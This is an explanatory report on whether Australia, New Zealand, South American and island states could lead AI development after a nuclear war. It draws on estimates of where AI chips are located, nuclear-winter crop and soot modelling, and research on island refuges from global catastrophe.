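# Could Southern Hemisphere and island states lead AI development after a nuclear war?

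## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear winter means the years of cold and darkness that would follow if burning cities sent large amounts of soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. Climate scientists measure that soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and their scenarios range from 5 Tg for a regional war to 150 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia. The whole planet would cool, but in the models the cooling does less harm in Australia, New Zealand, parts of South America and some islands than in the Northern Hemisphere countries that would probably do the fighting.

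The countries that lead in artificial intelligence are mostly in that second group. The United States and China, both nuclear powers, hold most of the world's AI chips, and their companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Taiwan makes nearly all of the best chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the island could be a cause of a war as well as a target in one.

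A nuclear war could therefore wreck the places that lead in AI and largely spare some states that have never been close to leading. Could those states then take the lead? Mild weather alone would not be enough, because they have few AI chips and cannot make more. Even a country that is not bombed would probably face trade isolation, meaning the loss of most or all imports, including fuel, spare parts and chips, for months or years.

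### Where the computing is today

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is not very informative. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the world's AI computing, therefore counts in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the conversion relies on paper specifications, real performance can differ, and most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval spanning about a factor of two.

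In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running. Computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, 20 million would become about 50 million by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation and less certain than the end-2025 total.

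In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) The dataset behind those shares covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) instead uses customs records and Chinese production data, and estimates that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

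The two methods agree on the American share and differ somewhat on the Chinese one. The lower Chinese figure is consistent with the group's separate estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total near 2 million, or a tenth of 20 million. The same researchers produced all these numbers, so the agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation.

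Whichever figure is right for China, the rest of the world has little. If the United States and China have 82% between them, Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states, the whole Southern Hemisphere and everyone else share the other 18%, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to research covered in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, large public cloud companies had AI chips for rent in 33 countries. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count leaves out privately owned clusters, so a country missing from it may still have some AI chips, though probably not many.

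Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. In peacetime, this makes location a weak guide to who benefits, because a customer on one continent can rent chips on another. Location would probably matter much more after a nuclear war, because if undersea cables were cut and the owner's headquarters were gone, a data centre would in practice belong to whoever controlled its site and power supply. This is an inference, since no source discusses the case, but it is the reason to count chips by territory when estimating what computing a surviving state would have.

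Replacing chips would be much harder than seizing them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, in factories (called fabs) that are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs fast memory, mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. All of these suppliers, like TSMC itself, are in the Northern Hemisphere, in a nuclear-armed state, an ally of one or a territory that one claims. Losing any of them for long would stop or sharply cut production for everybody, including countries far from any explosion. For years after a large war, the world's only AI chips might be those that already existed and still worked.

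### Running, adapting and training

A country can be capable in AI at three levels. The lowest is running a model that someone else has made. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves, but other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run without the developer's help. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models. The gap may be different for other skills.

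The next level is adapting, in which engineers train an existing model further on new material, changing its weights. A government might want a model that can answer questions about the country's laws or give sound advice on growing food with less sunlight. Adapting a model takes more skill and computing than running it, but usually far less than making it, because the model keeps most of what it has already learned.

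Training, the highest level, means making a new model from scratch. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and the final training run takes only part of their computing. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development computing went into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A country with only enough chips for one training run could not also run experiments to work out what to train, so it would have to rely largely on existing methods.

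In the literature on AI governance, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) makes a similar division, sorting countries by the chips that public cloud companies keep there. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to developing models, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries have none. In the count that ITPro covered, 24 of the 33 countries had hardware for training models and nine had hardware only for running them. Neither scheme has a separate category for adapting models, which matters more when a country can no longer buy a better one from abroad.

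The levels also differ in what a state can store in advance. Because weights are files, a university could save copies of the best open-weight models at little cost while the network still works. Chips are scarce and expensive, wear out, and can't be copied. So running models is the level most open to a small country, and training them is the least open.

### Absolute and relative leads

Even at a given level, "leading" can mean two things. A state would have an absolute lead if it could match the pre-war frontier, meaning that it could do with AI what the best-equipped developers could do the day before the war. It would have a relative lead if it were ahead of whoever else was left, even if all of them had fallen far below that frontier.

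An imaginary southern state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.1% of the end-2025 world total. Epoch AI estimates that at that date OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The state would have little more than 1% of OpenAI's computing, so an absolute lead in training is out of reach. Epoch AI also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Each run would therefore need some tens of thousands, and the state could perhaps manage one. With effort, it would have reproduced a model that OpenAI released in March 2023. But if no other surviving country could keep even 20,000 H100-equivalents in use, the state would rank first in the world, which is a relative lead but not an absolute one.

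The United States' 72% share of 20 million H100-equivalents is 14.4 million. If only 1% of those still worked after the war, it would have 144,000, seven times as many as the imaginary state. To fall behind on chips alone, it would have to lose more than 99.8% of them. This estimate is crude because the share and the total come from slightly different periods, but no plausible correction changes the conclusion. A southern state's relative lead would depend less on how many chips the bombs destroyed than on whether the damaged powers still had the electricity, engineers and political order to use the rest, and whether they had any resources to spare for AI while their people were hungry.

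If a war stopped chip production, the absolute standard would stay fixed at the pre-war frontier. In peacetime, a country that is behind has to keep advancing just to avoid falling further behind, because the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. After the war, a state that could run a stored open-weight model would already be within some months of the pre-war frontier in quality, though it could run far fewer copies and might be unable to improve the model.

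### What others have written

There appears to be no published study of which states would lead AI development after a nuclear war. Climate modellers have worked out where food could still grow. Researchers who study island refuges have asked where a technological society might persist, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that New Zealand could keep most of its technology. Work on the geography of AI computing assumes that peace and trade continue. Combining these lines of research requires inference at nearly every step.

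The closest discussion is *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), which is mainly about how AI might cause a nuclear war. The paper considers an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research and progress becomes much faster. Its argument builds on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight even though some bargain would leave both sides better off. One reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Today a state that breaks its word can expect retaliation later. A state far enough ahead in AI might soon be beyond retaliation, so it could not credibly promise to leave its rivals alone, and a rival that foresaw this might choose to fight now. Another reason is secrecy. When technology changes quickly, each side knows less about what the other has, and may go to war over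 a lead that does not exist.

Leaders can also blunder into war without any such logic. Cotton-Barratt expects a takeoff to make this more likely too, as events outpace decision-makers' understanding and national pride limits the deals they will accept. Cotton-Barratt's remedies include early agreements on sharing the power that AI brings, but the essay is critical of temporary pauses in AI development, which could make the period afterward more explosive.

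A war that started this way would affect the southern states' chances of leading in two ways, though Cotton-Barratt draws neither conclusion. An attacker trying to stop a rival's AI programme would have reason to target data centres, fabs and power stations. That would leave the great powers with fewer working chips than a war over something else, making a relative lead easier for the southern states to get. Frontier models would also be improving quickly at the time, so an open-weight model six months old could be far behind them, which would make an absolute lead harder to get.

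Cotton-Barratt discusses the aftermath only in a footnote, responding to the idea that a nuclear war might be a good thing if it halted AI. He thinks it more likely that a nuclear war would not come close to killing everyone, and that it would set the world economy back a long way without destroying most technological progress. In his view, the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI and less patience for caution. He offers no model or historical evidence for any of this, and does not say who the surviving powers would be. The survival of most know-how could help a southern state, but a good part of it would survive in America, China and Europe, which that state would have to outpace.

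*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates a 7% chance that a nuclear war delays transformative AI past 2043. It multiplies a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by a 70% chance that such a war would be severe enough to cause that delay. The 10% is a compromise between forecasts of world war on the prediction site Metaculus, at roughly 20% to 45%, and the 2% chance that a panel of forecasters and experts gave to a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The 70% is purely a judgement, made before most of today's AI chips existed. A larger stock of chips would leave survivors more to work with, which might shorten the delay. The forecast covers the world as a whole, so it doesn't address whether different countries would lead once AI development resumed.

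## What nuclear-winter models predict for the Southern Hemisphere

A country whose people are hungry is unlikely to put much effort into AI, so the southern states' chances depend first on whether they could still grow enough food. Climate and crop models can estimate food production, but their estimates depend on a long chain of causes that begins with fires and smoke, which are among the least certain parts.

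### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city releases a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, where a strong column of rising hot air carries the smoke upward. Black carbon, or soot, is the part of the smoke that matters most for the climate because it absorbs sunlight.

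How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above, it can stay for years. Soot can reach the stratosphere even if the fire doesn't push it that high, because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the surrounding air and make it rise. Climate scientists call this self-lofting. Smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 and the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere this way and stayed for months. Those fires produced at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, while the smallest war scenario assumes 5 Tg, at least about 250 times as much.

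In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. In the model, the resulting 5 Tg of soot rose into the stratosphere and spread around the globe. The soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount (its e-folding time), compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies.

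Soot reduces the sunlight reaching the ground. Land cools quickly and the ocean slowly, and less water evaporates, so less rain falls, especially in the summer monsoons. The climate scientist Joshua Coupe described a simulation of the 150 Tg case to Eos magazine. In it, the world was nearly 10°C colder than normal two or three years after the war. Sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%.

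Distance protects the Southern Hemisphere from the bombs but not from the soot, which is only slightly thinner there. The ocean gives better protection, because water stores so much heat that the sea surface cools far less than the continents do. Most of the world's ocean is in the Southern Hemisphere, where it keeps nearby land milder. Most southern farmland is also closer to the equator than the farms of Canada or Russia, so temperatures there can fall further before crops fail.

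The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes four plausible wars in which every explosion is in the Northern Hemisphere. Distance would probably protect southern farms, ports and power lines from the blast, fires and local fallout, but not from the effects on climate.

### How the food study worked

The most detailed country-by-country estimates come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They simulated six amounts of soot in a global climate model, each starting on 15 May of Year 1. They then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model to simulate maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in every farming region. They used a fishery model to estimate the wild fish catch from changes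 in sea temperature and plankton growth.

To turn harvests into national food supplies, the researchers assumed that fruit, vegetables and other crops would decline in the same proportion as the four simulated ones. They also assumed that exporters would stop selling food abroad and that every country would use up its stores in Year 1. For each type of food, they removed trade with a simple ratio:

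food without trade = food with trade × (domestic production ÷ domestic supply)

If trade stopped, a country that grows twice as much food as it uses could lose half its harvest and still meet its normal needs. A country that relies on imports would face a shortage even if the weather stayed normal.

People could respond in three ways. In the Livestock case, farmers keep their animals as before. In the No Livestock case, farmers slaughter their animals in Year 1, and half of the grain the animals would have eaten goes to people. In the Partial Livestock case, people and animals each get half of the feed grain. Fishing intensifies in the last two cases.

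| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food, end of Year 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which China and Japan are also attacked. The final column uses the Partial Livestock case, which gives the fewest deaths without trade. It counts the people who would get no food if each country gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could. No government would ration so ruthlessly, so the column measures the shortage more than it forecasts deaths.

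In farming regions, the cooling peaks at 1.5°C in the 5 Tg case and 14.8°C in the 150 Tg case, and some of it lasts more than ten years. (During the last ice age, the global average temperature was about 5°C lower than now.) Global calories from the simulated crops fall by 7% after 5 Tg and by about 90% in the worst years after 150 Tg. Fish decline less, but people catch far too few to replace the lost crop calories.

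### Eight southern countries and three great powers

The next table gives the percentage change in calories from the main crops and sea fish in Year 2 for each amount of soot. The last column gives the number of people without food in the 150 Tg Partial Livestock case, alongside the 2010 population that Xia and colleagues used.

| Country | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 27 Tg | 37 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg | Without food, 150 Tg (millions) |
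|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −7.7 | −20.7 | +7.4 | +32.2 | +36.0 | +24.2 | 0 of 22.4 |
| New Zealand | −7.9 | −6.1 | −14.3 | −24.2 | −25.0 | −60.9 | 1.1 of 4.4 |
| Argentina | −2.5 | +7.4 | −7.5 | −18.4 | −32.7 | −73.9 | 0 of 40.4 |
| Uruguay | −4.2 | −8.7 | −3.0 | −18.6 | −35.4 | −62.1 | 0 of 3.4 |
| Brazil | −5.8 | −2.8 | −12.6 | −22.5 | −31.3 | −67.1 | 40.4 of 195.2 |
| Chile | +16.3 | −17.2 | +4.4 | +5.2 | −15.4 | −63.7 | 10.9 of 17.2 |
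| Indonesia | −2.4 | −1.5 | −13.9 | −17.1 | −26.9 | −64.5 | 122.7 of 240.7 |
| South Africa | −4.6 | −21.8 | −31.2 | −40.9 | −50.1 | −86.2 | 41.4 of 51.5 |
| United States | −13.8 | −50.6 | −67.0 | −81.2 | −90.2 | −99.7 | 307.4 of 312.2 |
| China | −14.2 | −47.7 | −64.2 | −77.4 | −82.8 | −98.6 | 1,361.3 of 1,367.4 |
| Russia | +6.0 | −64.3 | −84.2 | −90.1 | −90.3 | −99.3 | 141.9 of 143.6 |

Of these southern countries, only Australia has good harvests after a large war. Argentina loses nearly three quarters of its calories and Uruguay more than three fifths, but both can still feed everyone because they normally export so much. Chile loses about as much as Uruguay but lacks that surplus, and most of its people go without food. Being in the Southern Hemisphere does not by itself protect a country's harvest. South Africa's losses are about the same as the world average after 27 and 37 Tg, and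 larger after 47 and 150 Tg.

These results depend on countries not exporting food. When Xia and colleagues let trade continue in the 150 Tg case, the number of people without food rose from zero to 18 million in Argentina and doubled to 83 million in Brazil. To keep its engineers fed, a southern government would have to restrict exports while much of the world starved, and perhaps defend that decision by force.

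Australia can feed its population in every case that Xia and colleagues ran. The Cosmos magazine article *A nuclear war could starve five billion people* reported that New Zealand could too, but that depends on whether farmers keep their livestock. With 150 Tg of soot, nobody in New Zealand goes without food if farmers keep their animals, but 3.0 million of the 4.4 million people do if farmers slaughter them. Even with 5 Tg, slaughter leaves a million people short of food. The likely reason is that New Zealand's animals live mainly on grass, which people cannot eat, so killing them frees little grain.

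### How solid is the Australian result?

Australia is the only one of the eight whose food production rises after the largest war, mainly because of wheat, which supplies almost half of the country's calories once trade stops. In the crop model, Australian wheat benefits from cooler weather, or at least loses little. Because Australia grows very little rice, maize or soybeans, the wheat result largely determines the estimate for everything else, including the fruit and vegetables that the model didn't simulate.

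Xia and colleagues simulated spring wheat and assumed that winter wheat would respond in the same way. They acknowledge that this may understate losses of winter wheat, because it grows through colder months. Australian farmers sow most of their wheat in autumn and it grows through the winter, so the model may understate their losses. The crop model also leaves out killing frosts and shortages of irrigation water. It doesn't include losses of fuel and fertiliser either, which could be serious for a country cut off from trade.

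The national figures should be read cautiously because they don't change steadily as the amount of soot increases. Australian output falls by 21% after 16 Tg of soot and rises by 7% after 27 Tg, and Chile's changes direction three times. The researchers ran each case above 5 Tg only once, and the table covers a single year, so part of the pattern could be an ordinary good or bad season. Some other national figures are plainly artefacts. For instance, the Gambia's output rises by 843% after 150 Tg. The researchers explain that tropical dry regions with almost no yield in the normal simulation can show huge percentage gains.

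Even so, Australia would probably have enough food if its harvest fell by half instead of rising by a quarter. In the simulations, Argentina and Uruguay still feed everyone after losing 60–75% of their calories, and Australia is also a large grain exporter. Xia and colleagues don't report this result for Australia; it is an inference from the other exporters.

Xia and colleagues' national averages are based on the assumption that each country shares its food evenly, but Australia's cities are far from much of its grain, and moving it takes fuel. They also expect refugees from Asia and elsewhere to come to Australia and New Zealand. In the 150 Tg case, about 123 million people in Indonesia alone would be without food. If 1% of them reached Australia, its 2010 population would grow by more than 5%.

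Some of the study's other omissions make it too pessimistic. It leaves out hardier crop varieties, greenhouses and foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar made from wood. These might matter most in industrial countries like the United States. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, argues that such adaptation, together with continued trade, could reduce the famine. If that is right, the damaged north would recover more than the table suggests, and the south's advantage would shrink.

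### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, and critics have concentrated on that assumption. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, re-examined a war between India and Pakistan fought with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs. It simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere. Most of the black carbon stayed low in the atmosphere, where weather could remove it, and the long global cooling largely disappeared.

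They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed directly in the upper troposphere, 9 to 13 kilometres up, and got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on what soot does once it is high up. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, traces their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

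Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in a suburban district with much less fuel than a South Asian city centre, and had stopped the simulation too soon. The Los Alamos team then simulated a far heavier fuel load, about 73 grams per square centimetre. This produced a firestorm, with air moving at up to 180 metres per second, but little soot reached the stratosphere. The objection about the simulation's length still applies, since the new run covered only a few hours and self-lofting takes days. It is serious because the team's own test shows that soot left in the upper troposphere is enough to cool the planet.

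*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, used a weather model to simulate individual fire plumes and passed the soot to a climate model. The plumes reached the upper troposphere, closer to the height the university groups assume. But a burning city releases a lot of water vapour, which may condense on the soot and bring it down in rain before sunlight can lift it higher. The National Academies call this wet removal "a major unknown".

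Their review found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities burn, what the fires emit and how high the smoke goes. It included no new modelling and reached no conclusion about which side was right. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university and civilian scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while weapons-laboratory scientists mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has shaped their judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new assessment in 2027.

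The amount of soot depends on the number and choice of targets as much as on the physics. The 150 Tg case requires 4,400 weapons to hit cities. The largest war in the National Academies' review involves 2,000 weapons, and the committee recommends that future scenarios include targets outside cities. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg, or about 34 Tg if only half hit cities. This calculation is crude and relies on the university groups' view of fires, but the lower figure is close to existing intermediate estimates of about 30 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia. On present evidence, 150 Tg looks like a bad case rather than the most likely one.

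### Ultraviolet light after the smoke clears

Soot also heats the stratosphere and helps destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and much skin cancer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses existing simulations to estimate the effect on UV-B at ground level. After 5 Tg of soot, UV-B rises within the first few years, by about 20% at its peak in a 2021 simulation and by up to 55% in a 2025 simulation with newer chemistry. This early increase is mainly in the northern middle and high latitudes.

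In a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, the soot is thick enough to cut UV-B by about 90% within six months. It then thins out faster than the ozone recovers, and by years 8 and 9 UV-B is about 40% above normal. Over Antarctica, UV-B more than doubles at this stage, and the summer UV index in the southern polar region passes 45, where the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

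The direct death toll from extra ultraviolet light is small compared with famine. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths worldwide over a century after a 5 Tg war, and a net reduction after a 150 Tg war because the early years would be dark. Harm to crops could matter more for southern states, but nobody has measured it. The crop model behind the country results leaves out ultraviolet light. New Zealand and southern Argentina are nearer to Antarctica than most farmland, so their later years of recovery may be harder than the model predicts.

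### Small, middling and large injections

After a small injection of around 5 Tg of soot, the Southern Hemisphere has almost no climate advantage. The United States, China and Russia can all feed their people if they divert half of their livestock feed grain to human food (the Partial Livestock case). The loss of trade is a larger danger to AI. In the same case, Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips, cannot feed 15 million of its 23 million people without food trade, but can feed everyone if trade continues.

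If the Los Alamos team is right about fires, even a war between the great powers might produce little soot. The war could still kill hundreds of millions of people and destroy power grids and data centres. The south's advantage would then be its undamaged infrastructure, and northern survivors could return to normal farming much sooner than in the other cases.

At medium soot injections, from about 27 to 47 Tg, food supplies in the north and south diverge. In the Partial Livestock case, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Indonesia can still feed everyone. Chile falls short only at the top of the range, while South Africa has between 5 and 17 million people without food. China has between 758 million and 1.1 billion without food, and Russia has more than 110 million. The United States can feed everyone at 27 Tg if it diverts half of its feed grain to people, but 115 million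 go without food if it keeps its livestock as before. At 47 Tg, about 200 million go without even with the diversion. These figures exclude bomb damage, so the United States would be worse off if it fought in the war itself.

In the 150 Tg scenario, more than 98% of the people in the United States, China and Russia have no food by the end of Year 2, while Australia, Argentina and Uruguay can feed everyone and New Zealand can if it keeps its herds. Brazil could feed about four fifths of its people, and Indonesia about half. A relative lead for the south is most plausible in this scenario, but it is not guaranteed. In the model, American farms escape the bombs and still feed 4.8 million people, more than New Zealand's population in 2010, and those people would be living among whatever remained of the world's largest stock of AI chips.

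## What research on island refuges says about keeping a technological society

A country can have plenty of food and still lose its industry. Farms need diesel and spare parts, power stations need imported components, and data centres need electricity and engineers who have enough to eat. The useful research for AI is therefore about which places would keep their factories, institutions and technical skills after a global catastrophe. Few people study this, and they have written mostly about islands.

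### From survival to industry

Earlier work on refuges was about whether anyone would survive. *Islands as Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2019) is part of a literature that also includes proposals for bunkers, converted nuclear submarines and colonies on the Moon or Mars. Such a refuge succeeds if a small group survives the disaster, even if no one in it can repair a power grid.

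Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in New Zealand, then compared whole countries. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, ranked island states on several kinds of measure but left open how much weight each should get. Their later work on nuclear winter has the same problem.

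King and Jones (2021) give the clearest account of keeping a technological society, and not just a population, in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*. By complexity they mean specialised jobs, government institutions, advanced technology and trade. Most places would lose much of this in a global collapse, and King and Jones call a country that keeps an appreciable part of it a node of persisting complexity. They expect such nodes to form mainly because of favourable starting conditions, and only to a small degree because of government planning.

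To find candidates, they took the 20 best-placed countries in an existing index of readiness for climate change. They gave each country one to five points for farmland per person, for distance from large foreign populations, and for self-sufficiency in energy and manufacturing. Five countries scored more than 10 out of 15, and King and Jones rated those five with a simple formula:

rating = points out of 15 ÷ rank in the climate index

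New Zealand came first with 6.5, followed by Iceland with 1.2, the United Kingdom and Australia with 1 each, and Ireland with 0.6.

New Zealand's large lead comes mostly from dividing each country's points by its rank in the climate index. New Zealand and Australia both scored 13 points, but New Zealand ranked second in the index and Australia thirteenth. Norway was excluded because its 9 points fell below the 10-point cut-off, but it ranked first in the index, so the same formula would have given it a rating of 9, well above New Zealand's. The index is also about slow warming, which makes it a poor guide to sudden cold, and its top 20 includes no South American country.

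King and Jones call their own scoring "simple and superficial", and they were not writing about nuclear war, so their list includes the United Kingdom, a nuclear power and a likely target. Their assumption that domestic manufacturing could keep power grids working at some level is a bigger problem for the question of AI. They also set aside the loss of imported fertiliser and farm machinery because they expect farmers to change their methods or find substitutes. A southern state would have to keep its grid working and replace or adapt to the loss of these farm imports before it could do much with AI.

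### Which islands could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson applied the idea of island refuges to nuclear winter in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (*Risk Analysis*, December 2022). They tested which islands could grow enough food, compared those islands on 13 factors that might help a society stay industrial, and studied New Zealand in more detail.

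The food test covers 38 island nations. Boyd and Wilson took the food energy each nation normally produces per person per day and reduced it by the percentage that Xia and colleagues' crop and climate modelling gives for that country. They eliminated any nation left with less than 2,200 kilocalories, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. After 150 Tg of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed. After 5 Tg, Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines passed too.

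The table's figures for these eight islands come from the preprint, which Boyd and Wilson released before peer review. Some numbers changed in the published paper. For example, New Zealand's loss of production after 150 Tg was about 58% in the preprint, while The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) gives it as 61%. The same five islands passed in both versions, according to a University of Otago press release (2023).

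| Island | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | After 27 Tg | After 150 Tg | Extra people it could feed after 150 Tg | Average rank on the 13 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 | 85 million | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 | 4.2 million | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 | 214,000 | 2.8 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 | 132,000 | not listed |
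| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 | 231,000 | not listed |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,322 | 1,948 | short by 145,000 | 4.7 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 | short by 44 million | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 | short by 61 million | 5.8 |

Boyd and Wilson used an earlier version of the crop results, so their figures for Australia imply a 27% loss after 150 Tg rather than the rise that Xia and colleagues published. The change from a loss to a rise between two versions of the same study is another reason not to trust the exact harvest figure, though even half of Australia's normal production would be nearly three times the threshold.

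Boyd and Wilson are more optimistic about New Zealand than Xia and colleagues, who found that some people there would go without food after 150 Tg unless farmers kept all their animals. Milk probably explains much of the difference. New Zealand's dairy exports contain more than three times as much energy as its people eat, and after 150 Tg they would still contain 142% as much. The country would probably need that milk, because *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* found that frost-resistant crops, at current production levels, could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson also assume that farms would still have fuel and that people would share the food fairly.

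### Thirteen factors and one average

The 13 factors are food, energy, communication, infrastructure, access to trading partners, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population. Boyd and Wilson measured nearly all of them with existing international statistics. For example, they measured communication by the share of people who use the internet and education by the share of adults who finished upper secondary school. They then ranked the eight islands on each factor and averaged the ranks, weighting every factor equally.

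Australia ranked first, partly because it has a food surplus, spends heavily on its military and produces more than three times the energy it uses. New Zealand and Iceland were close behind, and Indonesia was a distant fourth. Boyd and Wilson call the average "rough", and they add that Australia could be a military target or receive large numbers of refugees.

A single disastrous weakness barely changes an island's average rank. With eight islands and 13 equally weighted factors, falling from first place to last on one factor changes the average by 7 ÷ 13, or about half a place. New Zealand is fourth on energy among the six islands with listed figures. If it were last of all eight, its average would worsen from 2.5 to about 2.8, level with Iceland and still far ahead of Indonesia's 4.4. The energy measure is also too broad to show that New Zealand, though 76% self-sufficient in energy overall,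 imports all of its refined fuel.

Food shows the same weakness in the method. Indonesia and Mauritius rank fourth and fifth, although neither could feed its people after 150 Tg of soot. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could, but they rank no higher than joint sixth. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between countries are. In manufacturing, New Zealand is only two places behind Australia on the listed figures, but its share of world manufactured exports is less than a fifth of Australia's. Iceland's share is about a seventieth of Australia's.

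A stricter method would set a minimum for each essential and reject any country that missed one, as Boyd and Wilson did with food at the start. Applying the 150 Tg food test again would not change the top three. Requiring countries to produce their own liquid fuel would eliminate all three, since King and Jones report that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland are net importers. That requirement would be too harsh, because rationing could make a small supply last. The minimum should be the amount needed to keep farms, repair crews and power stations going, but the ranking contains no estimate of it.

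### Would New Zealand keep its technology?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argued that a nuclear winter would be unlikely to end civilisation for good. He wrote that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely targets and that their coastal climate would protect them from the worst cold. He found it hard to see why they would not survive with "most of their technology (and institutions) intact" (quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand in nuclear winter*).

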